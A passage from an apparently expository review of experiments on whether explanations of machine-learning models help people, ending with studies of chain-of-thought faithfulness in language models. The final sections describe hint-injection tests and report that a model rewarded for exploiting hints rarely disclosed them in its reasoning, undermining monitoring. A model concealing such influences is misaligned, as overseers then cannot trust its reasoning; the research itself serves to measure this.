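
The question was also confusing, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge. It showed people a single case but was about the whole model, and some of them named the feature that had decided that case. In a tree, that feature may well be at the end of a branch.

Participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing than the forest (p = 0.004 for education, p < 0.001 for housing). In the housing study, they also felt they understood the interpretable models less well (p = 0.014). The researchers think the additional information overwhelmed some people. In the education study, confused participants predicted outputs much less accurately than others, except when they saw the forest without SHAP, which had the least information. But that exception is based on 14 people, and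 people who struggle with such tasks may have been confused for other reasons.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

One argument for readable models is that people can see when to overrule them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with the last two apartments in their experiment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms and an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to its price for the invented apartment, as anyone who could see the weights could have worked out.

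But people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the invented apartment than people who didn't (p = 0.003). Their estimates for the real apartment were also less accurate (p < 0.001). The second experiment confirmed both results. On ordinary apartments, people followed the two-feature model with visible weights no more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden ones.

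The researchers considered two explanations. The weights might have distracted people from the odd layout. Or people who could predict the model well might have started from its high price and adjusted it too little. Two more experiments helped to narrow this down:

- In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who later saw the weights were then no worse at correcting its mistakes (p = 0.85 for the invented apartment).
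- In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model without having to guess its predictions first. Some also saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less (p < 0.001). With it, there was no significant difference.

The fourth experiment supports distraction as the explanation, because the problem persisted when nobody had to guess the model's prediction. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a warning could help people whatever had caused their mistake. Even so, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues make reasonable suggestions. They propose asking people for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the weights until somebody asks for them.

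These experiments can't show how people would have coped with a complex black box, or with a post-hoc explanation that misrepresented one. All the participants were laypeople, and they used one kind of model for one task.

### Judging pictures with heat maps and prototypes

Kim and colleagues asked a similar question about image classifiers. They ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each, most of whom knew little about machine learning. They tested one post-hoc method, Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map for an ordinary network, and three classifiers that are interpretable by design. BagNet scores small regions of a photograph and adds up the scores for each class, so its heat maps show the scores it uses. ProtoPNet is the prototype network described earlier, and ProtoTree is a decision tree in which each test checks whether a prototype is present.

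In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species of bird and had to choose the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the species names to stop participants relying on what they knew about birds.

| Results for birds | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
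|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Right species chosen when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Right species chosen when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not reported | not reported |

People believed most of the wrong predictions with every method. They were somewhat better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones with two of the interpretable models, ProtoPNet and BagNet. They believed correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones with ProtoPNet and 18 points more often with BagNet, but only five points more often with Grad-CAM and three with ProtoTree.

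Grad-CAM did best when people had to choose among four species and the model was right. This is partly because the heat maps often revealed which species the model favoured, and choosing that species gives the correct answer only if the model is right. Kim and colleagues also asked people which of the four species the model had chosen. People with Grad-CAM answered correctly 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. But when the model was wrong, they found the true species hardly more often than they would have by guessing. An explanation can therefore help people predict a model's output without helping them notice its mistakes.

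The comparison isn't entirely fair to the prototype models. ProtoTree has 511 tests and uses up to ten of them for one prediction, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants in the main study made only the last two decisions. For ProtoPNet, the researchers showed the matching patches but left out most of the technical details. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), which proposes its own method of evaluation, objects that hiding the scores and sorting the prototypes by species misrepresents how such models classify. It also considers detailed ratings unreliable because people interpret vague criteria differently. These are good reasons not to apply the results to the complete models. But if laypeople can't cope with the complete explanation, the model isn't readable for them, even if the explanation is faithful.

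Kim and colleagues also found that people's judgments of which patches look alike don't match the similarity scores of prototype models. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the two was practically zero (0.06). People had no trouble with decision trees, answering 86.5% of the questions about a simple example correctly, so the difficulty lay in the prototypes. This is consistent with Hoffmann and colleagues' attacks on ProtoPNet.

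Participants still wanted explanations, and said they would prefer a model without them only if it were at least 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, or 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one such as driving. The explanations had rarely helped them recognise a wrong prediction, so their preference isn't evidence that explanations are useful.

### Reading too much into a transparent model

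Someone who understands what an explanation contains may still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan and colleagues tested this with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. About half saw explanations of a logistic regression, and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree. Both models estimated a person's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). Since both models are readable and the researchers could verify the explanations, any misunderstanding must have come from how people read the explanations.

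Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- *Feature importance* was a bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall.
- A *decision surface* was a map of how one person's result changes as two features vary.
- A *counterfactual* was a sentence stating which change would lead to a different result.
- The *model architecture* was the full tree, or the regression formula with a table of its weights.

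For each explanation, people judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One statement was about something the explanation showed. The other was about something it didn't show, so the correct answer was "cannot infer". For example, a bar chart of feature importance may show that BMI matters a great deal, but not whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the predicted risk.

Participants were right about what an explanation showed 85% of the time for the decision surface, 68% for feature importance, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model architecture. They were much worse at recognising what they could not infer from an explanation. Even with the counterfactual, where they did best, only 39% correctly answered "cannot infer". On average, participants gave this answer 1.9 times in eight questions, although it was correct four times.

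The bar chart and the decision surface were the easiest explanations to understand, but people also over-interpreted them more often than the counterfactual. With the bar chart and the model architecture, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation didn't support one. A researcher who tests only whether people understand what an explanation shows would therefore rate the bar chart highly and miss the false conclusions people draw from it.

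The results for the full models are evidence that disclosing a model is not enough to explain it. People who were shown the whole tree or formula answered only half the questions about its contents correctly. They were also less likely to recognise the limits of an explanation when it described the tree than when it described the regression (p < 0.05). Xuan and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread a model when it seems simple.

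A complete model determines every prediction it makes, which complicates the results for the architecture. The statements that people supposedly couldn't judge there concerned the combined impact of several features, and a skilled reader might be able to work out some of these effects from the formula. "Cannot infer" is therefore less clearly the right answer than it is for the bar chart. The study does show that faithful explanations don't prevent false conclusions, but it has no black box, so it can't show whether people over-interpret transparent models more than opaque ones.

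### Letting an expert check the model

Defenders of interpretable models can reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong readers. The participants were mainly laypeople who spent about ten minutes on tasks with no consequences for them. But if an expert can find a fault in a model and have it corrected, everyone affected by the model benefits, including people who could not understand it themselves.

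Although their participants did worse with visible weights, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves used the weights to find a weakness in the model. They saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartment with three bathrooms. They say that this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box.

Bell and colleagues compare a black box to a television, which people can use without knowing how it produces a picture. The comparison suits a teacher who only needs to know what a model will predict, but not an auditor, who needs to understand how the model works, much as a repairer needs to understand the television.

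Whether experts actually find faults this way is a separate question, and Kaur and colleagues come closest to testing it. They altered American census data by introducing problems that data scientists often encounter, and trained two models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six data scientists examined an additive model and five examined an ensemble of trees with SHAP. The models were about equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904). The table shows how many of the eleven noticed each problem:

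| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit present conditions | 10 |
| Average age (38) replaces the real age of some high earners | 4 |
| Two features contain the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary groups | 3 |
| Three different labels for federal employees | 1 |

The replaced ages produced a visible spike at 38 in the model's predictions, but seven of the eleven still missed the problem. Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a tutorial. Many were inclined to deploy the model despite noticing suspicious things about it, and some still were after seeing nonsensical explanations. This was less common among more experienced people. How well people did depended on the tool, but they trusted both tools too much. The tools differed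 in their charts as well as their underlying models, so the study can't isolate the effect of using an interpretable model.

These results weaken the reply, but an audit can succeed even if most experts miss the problem. If each of ten independent reviewers had a one in eleven chance of noticing the duplicate labels, there would be about a 61% chance that at least one would notice them. Publishing a readable model allows many reviewers to check it, though this helps only if somebody listens when a single reviewer objects.

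Experience doesn't guarantee a more careful reading either. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, gave SHAP charts to 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists who were exploring data on *Titanic* passengers. The novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and the experts 74.2%, but with groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. Novices studied the charts thoroughly and tended to let them guide the analysis, so they risked relying on the charts too much. Experts started with their own hypotheses and only skimmed the charts. The study didn't include an interpretable model for comparison, so it can't show whether experts would have read one more closely.

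Naqvi and colleagues also report discarding their first round of recruits, 400 people who had scored high on a test of AI knowledge. In interviews, most turned out to know much less than their scores suggested, and they were using generative AI during the study. If the older experiments were repeated online, participants' answers might therefore no longer show what they themselves understand.

A readable model also gives an auditor a kind of certainty that none of these experiments measured. If sex has a nonzero weight in a linear model, the model uses it, whereas an auditor who sees sex in a SHAP chart still has to rule out an error in the method. A weight of zero proves that the model doesn't use sex directly, but the auditor would need data to check for indirect use through a related feature such as occupation. To measure this advantage, researchers could plant the same fault in a readable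 model and a black box, give both to auditors, and count the faults they find and the false alarms they raise.

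## Measuring whether an explanation improves decisions

A doctor may understand an explanation of a model's output perfectly and still make the same decision she would have made without it. Tests of understanding can't detect this because they don't measure decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves the decisions people make. They also calculate the most that an explanation could improve those decisions. When a researcher finds no improvement, this helps her tell whether people failed to use the explanation or it couldn't have helped them.

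### The best possible score

In this framework, a *decision task* has four parts: the actions a person can choose, the possible states of the world, a utility u(a, s) for taking action a when the state is s, and a prior probability for each state. In Guo and colleagues' main example, a doctor decides whether a patient should have a biopsy. Doing the biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't, and not doing it scores 0.5 either way. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease (an invented figure).

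If the doctor knows nothing about individual patients, a biopsy for everybody scores 0.4 on average and a biopsy for nobody scores 0.5. The best score without information is therefore 0.5:

R∅ = max over a of E[ u(a, s) ]

A *signal* V is any information the doctor gets before deciding, such as a test result. An ideal reasoner works out the probability of disease for each value of the signal and then takes the best action:

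R_V = average over v of ( max over a of E[ u(a, s) | V = v ] )

The value of the signal is R_V − R∅. The table compares two invented signals that each split the patients into two equal groups.

| Signal | Risk in the two groups | Best actions | Best score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 for everybody | No biopsy | 0.5 | |
| Strong | 0.70 and 0.10 | Biopsy for the first group only | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.1 |
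| Weak | 0.45 and 0.35 | No biopsy for either group | 0.5 | 0 |

The weak signal correctly shows which patients are at greater risk, but it never changes what the doctor should do, because a biopsy is worthwhile only when the risk is above 0.5. If skipping the biopsy scored 0.42 instead, the same signal would be worth 0.015, because the patients with a risk of 0.45 should then have a biopsy. The value of an explanation therefore depends on its content and on how serious each kind of mistake is. When people disagree about how serious the mistakes are, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every possible threshold and reporting the lowest value.

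### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Suppose the doctor has the patient's record x and the model's prediction ŷ, and a program computes an explanation z from these two. Guo and colleagues prove that the explanation can't raise the best possible score:

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

An ideal reasoner who has the record x and the prediction ŷ could compute the explanation z herself. Two patients with the same record and prediction also have the same explanation, so the explanation can't help her tell them apart. Seeing it therefore doesn't change her probabilities or her best action. If the record contains everything the model used, the prediction is redundant for the same reason. The proof also covers interpretable models, because the route through a decision tree depends only on the student's marks.

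This ideal reasoner knows, among other things, how often patients with each combination of record and prediction have the disease. Real doctors don't know this, so under the proposition explanations could still help them, but only if they can't extract everything from the record and the prediction themselves. The proposition also applies only to readers who have both the record and the prediction. A bank clerk who sees a credit score but not the applicant's file learns something new from an explanation that mentions two missed payments.

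Guo and colleagues describe how explanations might help people who reason imperfectly. A doctor who takes in the patient's record imprecisely might find a short list of important features easier to use. A doctor who judges the risks correctly but chooses carelessly could use the explanation to estimate whether the prediction is right. Someone who knows nothing about how the features or predictions relate to the disease has no basis for judging the explanation. It would help them only if it contained direct information about the disease, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

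### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues compare what people could gain with what they do gain, using three quantities:

- The *theoretic value* is R_X − R∅, the most that anybody could gain by using the record X perfectly. It depends on the task and is the same for every explanation.
- The *human-complementary value* is R_X − R_H. Here R_H is the best score of an ideal reasoner who sees only the decisions people made without the explanation. The difference is the useful information that those decisions don't yet contain.
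- The *behavioural value* is B − B₀, where B is people's average score with the explanation and B₀ their average score without it. Researchers estimate it by giving the explanation to people at random.

In the same invented example, suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients have a risk of 0.7, based on their records, and the other 500 have a risk of 0.1.

| Who decides | Biopsies in the high-risk group | Biopsies in the low-risk group | Average score |
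|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner without the records | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Doctors without the explanation | 400 | 100 | 0.54 |
| Doctors with the explanation | 450 | 50 | 0.57 |
| Ideal reasoner with the records | 500 | 0 | 0.60 |

The theoretic value is 0.10, the human-complementary value is 0.06 and the behavioural value is 0.03, so the doctors gained half of what they had left to gain.

The human-complementary value measures the information in people's decisions, not how good those decisions are. If the doctors had done biopsies on exactly the wrong patients, an ideal reasoner could have reversed every decision and scored 0.60. The human-complementary value would then be zero, even though an explanation that made the doctors notice their mistake would help them enormously. Guo and colleagues note that the behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation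 do worse than they could by using the prior alone. They consider this a sign of a badly designed task, since telling people the prior could have improved their decisions.

They also applied the framework to diagnosing heart dysfunction from hospital records and chest X-rays. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the score without information. The explanations they tried (LIME, SHAP and examples of similar patients) contained much less information by themselves. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the human decisions contained almost no useful information. But the researchers inferred these decisions by applying rules to radiology reports, so this result isn't good evidence about what information real doctors lack.

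### Two experiments re-analysed

Guo and colleagues then re-analysed two experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. The behavioural value here is the change in the share of correct answers.

| Task and explanation | Behavioural value | 95% confidence interval |
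|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews: heatmap of the words that mattered to the model | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Deceptive reviews: similar examples | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Deceptive reviews: heatmap of random words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews: four kinds of explanation | 0.00 to 0.01 | |
| Beer reviews: four kinds of explanation | −0.02 to 0.00 | |

The framework offers a reason for the difference between the tasks. People were poor at spotting deceptive reviews, and their decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, so they had much to gain. In the sentiment tasks, the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions lacked. Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted this failure. That is plausible, but they already knew the results, so their analysis doesn't test the claim.

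The random heatmaps don't fit this account well. They highlighted words chosen without regard to importance, yet they produced most of the improvement that the real heatmaps did. The confidence intervals overlap, so it is unclear how much the choice of words mattered, or whether it mattered at all. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. A researcher who compared the real heatmap only with no heatmap would have credited the whole gain of 0.10 to the model's reasons.

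Jacovi and Goldberg only imagined a system that highlighted random words, but Lai and Tan tested random highlighting, and people made better decisions with it. This is also evidence against the claim that an explanation must be faithful to be useful. Pinto and Paquette could reply that the highlighting helped people read but explained nothing. If so, better decisions aren't enough to show that an *explanation* was useful. Researchers also need a group that sees a fake explanation in the same format, as in the studies of placebic explanations.

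The comparisons with an ideal reasoner are less exact than the behavioural values. Every review is different, so a reasoner fitted to the dataset could memorise which ones were deceptive and get a perfect score. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues group similar reviews and calculate the best score for the groups. They advise researchers to give participants the same grouped information, because otherwise people may know more than the ideal reasoner. The participants in these older experiments had read the original reviews, so their best possible score is uncertain.

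### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Guo and colleagues mistakenly cite it as a meta-analysis of 370 studies.

Hedges' g measures the difference between two groups' average performance in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). Neither an explanation from the AI nor a display of its confidence made a significant difference to either result.

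Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less emphasis on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. Their evidence is weaker than one would expect from a count of 370, because the experiments with explanations also differed from those without in their tasks, participants and AI systems. They also put all explanations into one category, so an average near zero could hide some that help and others that do harm, much as averaging Guo and colleagues' two re-analyses would hide the difference between hotel and beer reviews.

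The more recent *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, read and combine experiments on generative AI. Its October 2026 run includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As before, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone (g = −0.35). In contrast to the earlier evidence, gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

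This doesn't establish that the explanations caused the larger gains. The comparison is again between different experiments, and the researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. They call these analyses exploratory. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage by hand. A gain over people working alone includes the benefit of the AI's answer. To isolate the explanation's effect, an experiment has to compare people who see the answer and the explanation with people who see only the answer.

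In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues randomly assigned 300 online workers to predict either whether a person had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. A third of the workers had no AI help, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and an if-then rule that explained it. Each worker judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether their answer was right.

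In the income task, the AI was right about 84% of the time, and its predictions made workers more accurate. Adding the rule made no significant difference (p = 0.28). In the reoffending task, where the AI was right about 69% of the time, neither the predictions nor the rules significantly improved on the workers' own judgment. The study had about 50 people in each group and was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small benefit.

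### Following wrong advice

*Over-reliance* means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong. People's average accuracy can rise even when over-reliance gets worse. In an invented example, a model is right in 80% of cases with two possible answers. Without an explanation, people follow right advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time. With an explanation, these figures rise to 80% and 60%. People's accuracy increases from 68% to 72%, so the behavioural value is positive, but they catch 40% of the model's mistakes instead of 60%.

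If the model is right in only 60% of cases, the same change in people's behaviour lowers their accuracy from 66% to 64%. An explanation that only makes a model more persuasive can therefore look useful in an experiment with an accurate model and do harm with a less accurate one. Researchers can detect this by reporting separately how often people accept right and wrong advice. Alufaisan and colleagues found that people could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but the explanations didn't significantly improve this ability.

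People who are good at a task may be better at deciding when to overrule a model. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People's changes to the AI's answers did more harm than good with hotel reviews, but with birds, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Across the 2024 meta-analysis, combinations also did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know the task well also know when to trust themselves, though they didn't test this directly. If they are right, how well an explanation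 works may depend more on the reader's skill than on the kind of model.

### Fraud analysts at work

Most participants so far were laypeople doing unfamiliar tasks, but two experiments used professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real card payments to an online shop. A random forest had given each payment a risk score, and the analysts mainly examined payments whose scores were neither clearly low nor clearly high.

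In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first showed three analysts the details of each payment, then added the model's score, and finally added a list of six important features. The lists came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for ensembles of trees. Half of the payments were fraudulent. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15% and let analysts pass suspicious payments to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

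| What the analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds | 2022: accuracy | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
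| Details, score and random features | | | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | | | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the 2021 experiment, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this improvement as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. Even with explanations, the analysts were less accurate than when they saw only the payment details.

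The 2022 experiment also measured the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through wrong decisions. The researchers valued approving a legitimate $100 order at $400, including the customer's expected future orders. They assumed that wrongly rejecting such an order costs the shop only $80, because some customers pay another way and most return, and that missing a fraudulent $100 order costs it $300.

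Accuracy doesn't reflect these differences. An analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than in any row of the table, but would lose about 13% of possible revenue if all payments were equally large, which is also more than in any row. LIME had the table's highest accuracy but also its highest loss, though that loss wasn't significantly different from the loss with the score alone.

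On this measure, the analysts did not do significantly better with any explanation than with the score alone, and they did no better with real explanations than with fake ones. Taken together, the three real methods also made them significantly slower (p = 0.03). The analysts nevertheless rated the information higher with LIME or SHAP, and they were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME, compared with 24% with only the score. They rated the fake explanations much lower, so they noticed that something was wrong, but this didn't change how well they decided.

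These are the most realistic experiments described here, but both used the same three analysts, and the researchers randomly assigned payments, not analysts. In the second experiment, the analysts saw SHAP first among the explanations and the fake ones last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by then, which would make the fake ones look better. Neither experiment included an interpretable model. The researchers also didn't calculate how well anyone could have done with the payment details, so we can't tell whether the explanations failed to convey useful information or there was little left to convey.

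Earlier applied work shows why an explanation needs to be compared with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss a study in which five anaesthetists who had a model with SHAP explanations anticipated low blood oxygen better than anaesthetists who had no model. The prediction alone might have produced the whole benefit.

### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that these results are disappointing because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the prediction, and most tasks don't allow easy verification with any kind of explanation. Suppose a program reports an error in an invoice and points to two entries that don't add up to the stated total. The reader can verify the error by checking the sum. If a model instead predicts that a student will fail and points to a low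 test mark, the reader can check the mark but not the prediction.

Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can improve decisions without letting the reader verify the prediction, because the explanation may be correlated with whether the prediction is right. In an invented version of the husky example, the classifier is right in 80% of cases. In three quarters of cases the explanation highlights the animal, and the classifier is right 90% of the time. In the other quarter it highlights snow, and the classifier is right 50% of the time. A person who can identify the dogs herself with 70% accuracy would be right in 80% of cases if she always followed the classifier. If she learned to follow it only when the explanation highlighted the animal, and otherwise used her own judgment, she would be right in 85% of cases without verifying any prediction.

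This example shows that, at least in theory, verification isn't the only way an explanation can help, contrary to Fok and Weld's claim. It is less clear whether people use such correlations in practice. The fraud analysts recognised that the fake explanations were poor, but this made their decisions no better or worse. Verification may therefore remain the most dependable way for an explanation to help. Researchers could test this with Guo and colleagues' framework by measuring whether easily verified explanations have a higher behavioural value across many tasks.

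### Decisions that accuracy doesn't measure

The framework needs data that includes the true state, which nobody ever learns for many important decisions. A bank doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. A hospital that doesn't do a biopsy may never learn whether the patient had the disease, which is a problem even in Guo and colleagues' example. Researchers can use a substitute, such as the blood tests in the study of chest X-rays, but then the estimate of the explanation's value is only as reliable as the substitute.

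The chosen utility function can also leave out what the reader needs. A loan applicant may want an explanation to help her decide whether to appeal. If it convinces her that the bank applied its rules correctly, she has learned something worth knowing, but the bank's decision stays the same. The explanation would therefore have zero value in an experiment where utility is the number of correct loan decisions. The Court of Justice requires that people be able to understand and challenge an automated decision, and this is hard to measure by the accuracy of those decisions.

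Other readers want to know how to get a different result. Guo and colleagues cite work by Cheon and colleagues (2025) on *feature responsiveness scores*, which are explanations for these readers. A feature can be important to a prediction even if a person can't use it to change the prediction. This is true of age, which no one can change, but it can also be true of features that a person can change.

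The score M, which is entirely readable, provides an example. The failing student's score is 37.25, below the invented cut-off of 45. Suppose the university lets him retake one piece of work:

| Work he retakes | Present mark | Lowest whole mark that removes the flag |
|---|---|---|
| First quiz | 60 | None, since even 100 isn't enough |
| Second quiz | 40 | 92 |
| Third quiz | 30 | 69 |
| First test | 35 | 50 |

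He can't learn this from the weights alone. He would have to combine them with his marks, the cut-off and the highest possible mark, and then judge which improvement he could realistically make. If the explanation were presented as this table, he could skip most of those steps.

One could also treat his choice as a decision task. The actions would be the four retakes, the unknown state the marks he would get, and the utility 1 if the flag disappeared, minus an amount for the effort. But a university that measured only how accurately lecturers identify failing students would not collect the data needed to evaluate this explanation.

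## Explanations of large language models

Somebody had to work out a table from the score's weights before the failing student could see which retake would help him. A large language model can write an explanation itself, in ordinary sentences, whenever a user asks. Such a model is a neural network that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. It produces an answer one token at a time. Its billions of parameters make it a black box.

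Users can read the reasons the model writes. Researchers can also look for meaningful features in the numbers inside the model, or build a language model that is easier to interpret.

### Reasons written by the model

A *chain of thought* is text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought. A model can also write a justification after it has answered. Both kinds of text are usually intelligible and plausible, because developers train language models on human writing and reward answers that people like. Neither quality is evidence of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned.

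When a model produces an answer after a chain of thought, its input includes both the question and the reasoning. Something in the question can therefore determine the answer without appearing in the reasoning, even though the reasoning might seem more trustworthy than a later justification because the model uses it as input.

Researchers often test for this by inserting a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
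2. They ask again, adding a hint that favours a particular wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the chain of thought gives the hint as a reason.

The faithfulness rate is the share of cases kept in step 3 that pass the check in step 4. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models from 2025 and early 2026 whose parameters anyone can download. A written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the attempts. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted the rate poorly.

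Young measured faithfulness in two ways. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words, and a panel of three language models judged only the cases where the program found none.

| Hint | Claude's judgment | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
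| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The difference is probably large for the professor's opinion because the word search counts any mention of a professor. A chain of thought might mention the professor, work through the chemistry and then present the hinted answer as the result of that work. A reader would know that the hint was there, but not that it had changed the answer. The measure also affects which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B is first with the word search and panel (98.9%) but seventh with Claude as the judge (68.3%).

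DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the rates differ because his hints were more explicit and his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and that the model may also have changed between the studies. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model. Even if the rate were 100%, showing that the model always mentioned the hint the researchers planted, its reasoning could still omit other influences.

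### What appears in the reasoning but not in the answer

Many users read only the final answer. Young searched the chains of thought and the answers for words connected with the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that answers almost never mention a hint that the reasoning leaves out. A word search is a crude measure of faithfulness, but the difference is large enough to matter. A user who saw only GPT-OSS-120B's answer could not discover that a hint had influenced it, though a developer with access to the reasoning often could.

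Developers also want to monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can be informative for this purpose even if it doesn't fully match the model's computation. A monitor needs the text to show the dangerous influences and can tolerate other omissions. But Young also cites a discouraging result from the Anthropic study. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, which is the kind of behaviour a monitor would need to detect, the model mentioned the hints in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

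### Predicting the model's answer to a related question

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that hint tests will become uninformative as models improve, because better models will stop following misleading hints. Young's results show that this hadn't yet happened with the models he tested. Mayne and colleagues propose a test of *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well a reader of the model's reasons can predict its answers to related questions. This test doesn't depend on misleading the model.

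Suppose a model predicts heart disease for one patient and explains why. A reader then has to predict the model's answer for a similar patient who is ten years younger. If age was decisive, a faithful explanation should help. If A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ the share with it, the score is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For example, an increase from 70% to 79% gives a score of 30%, because the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error.

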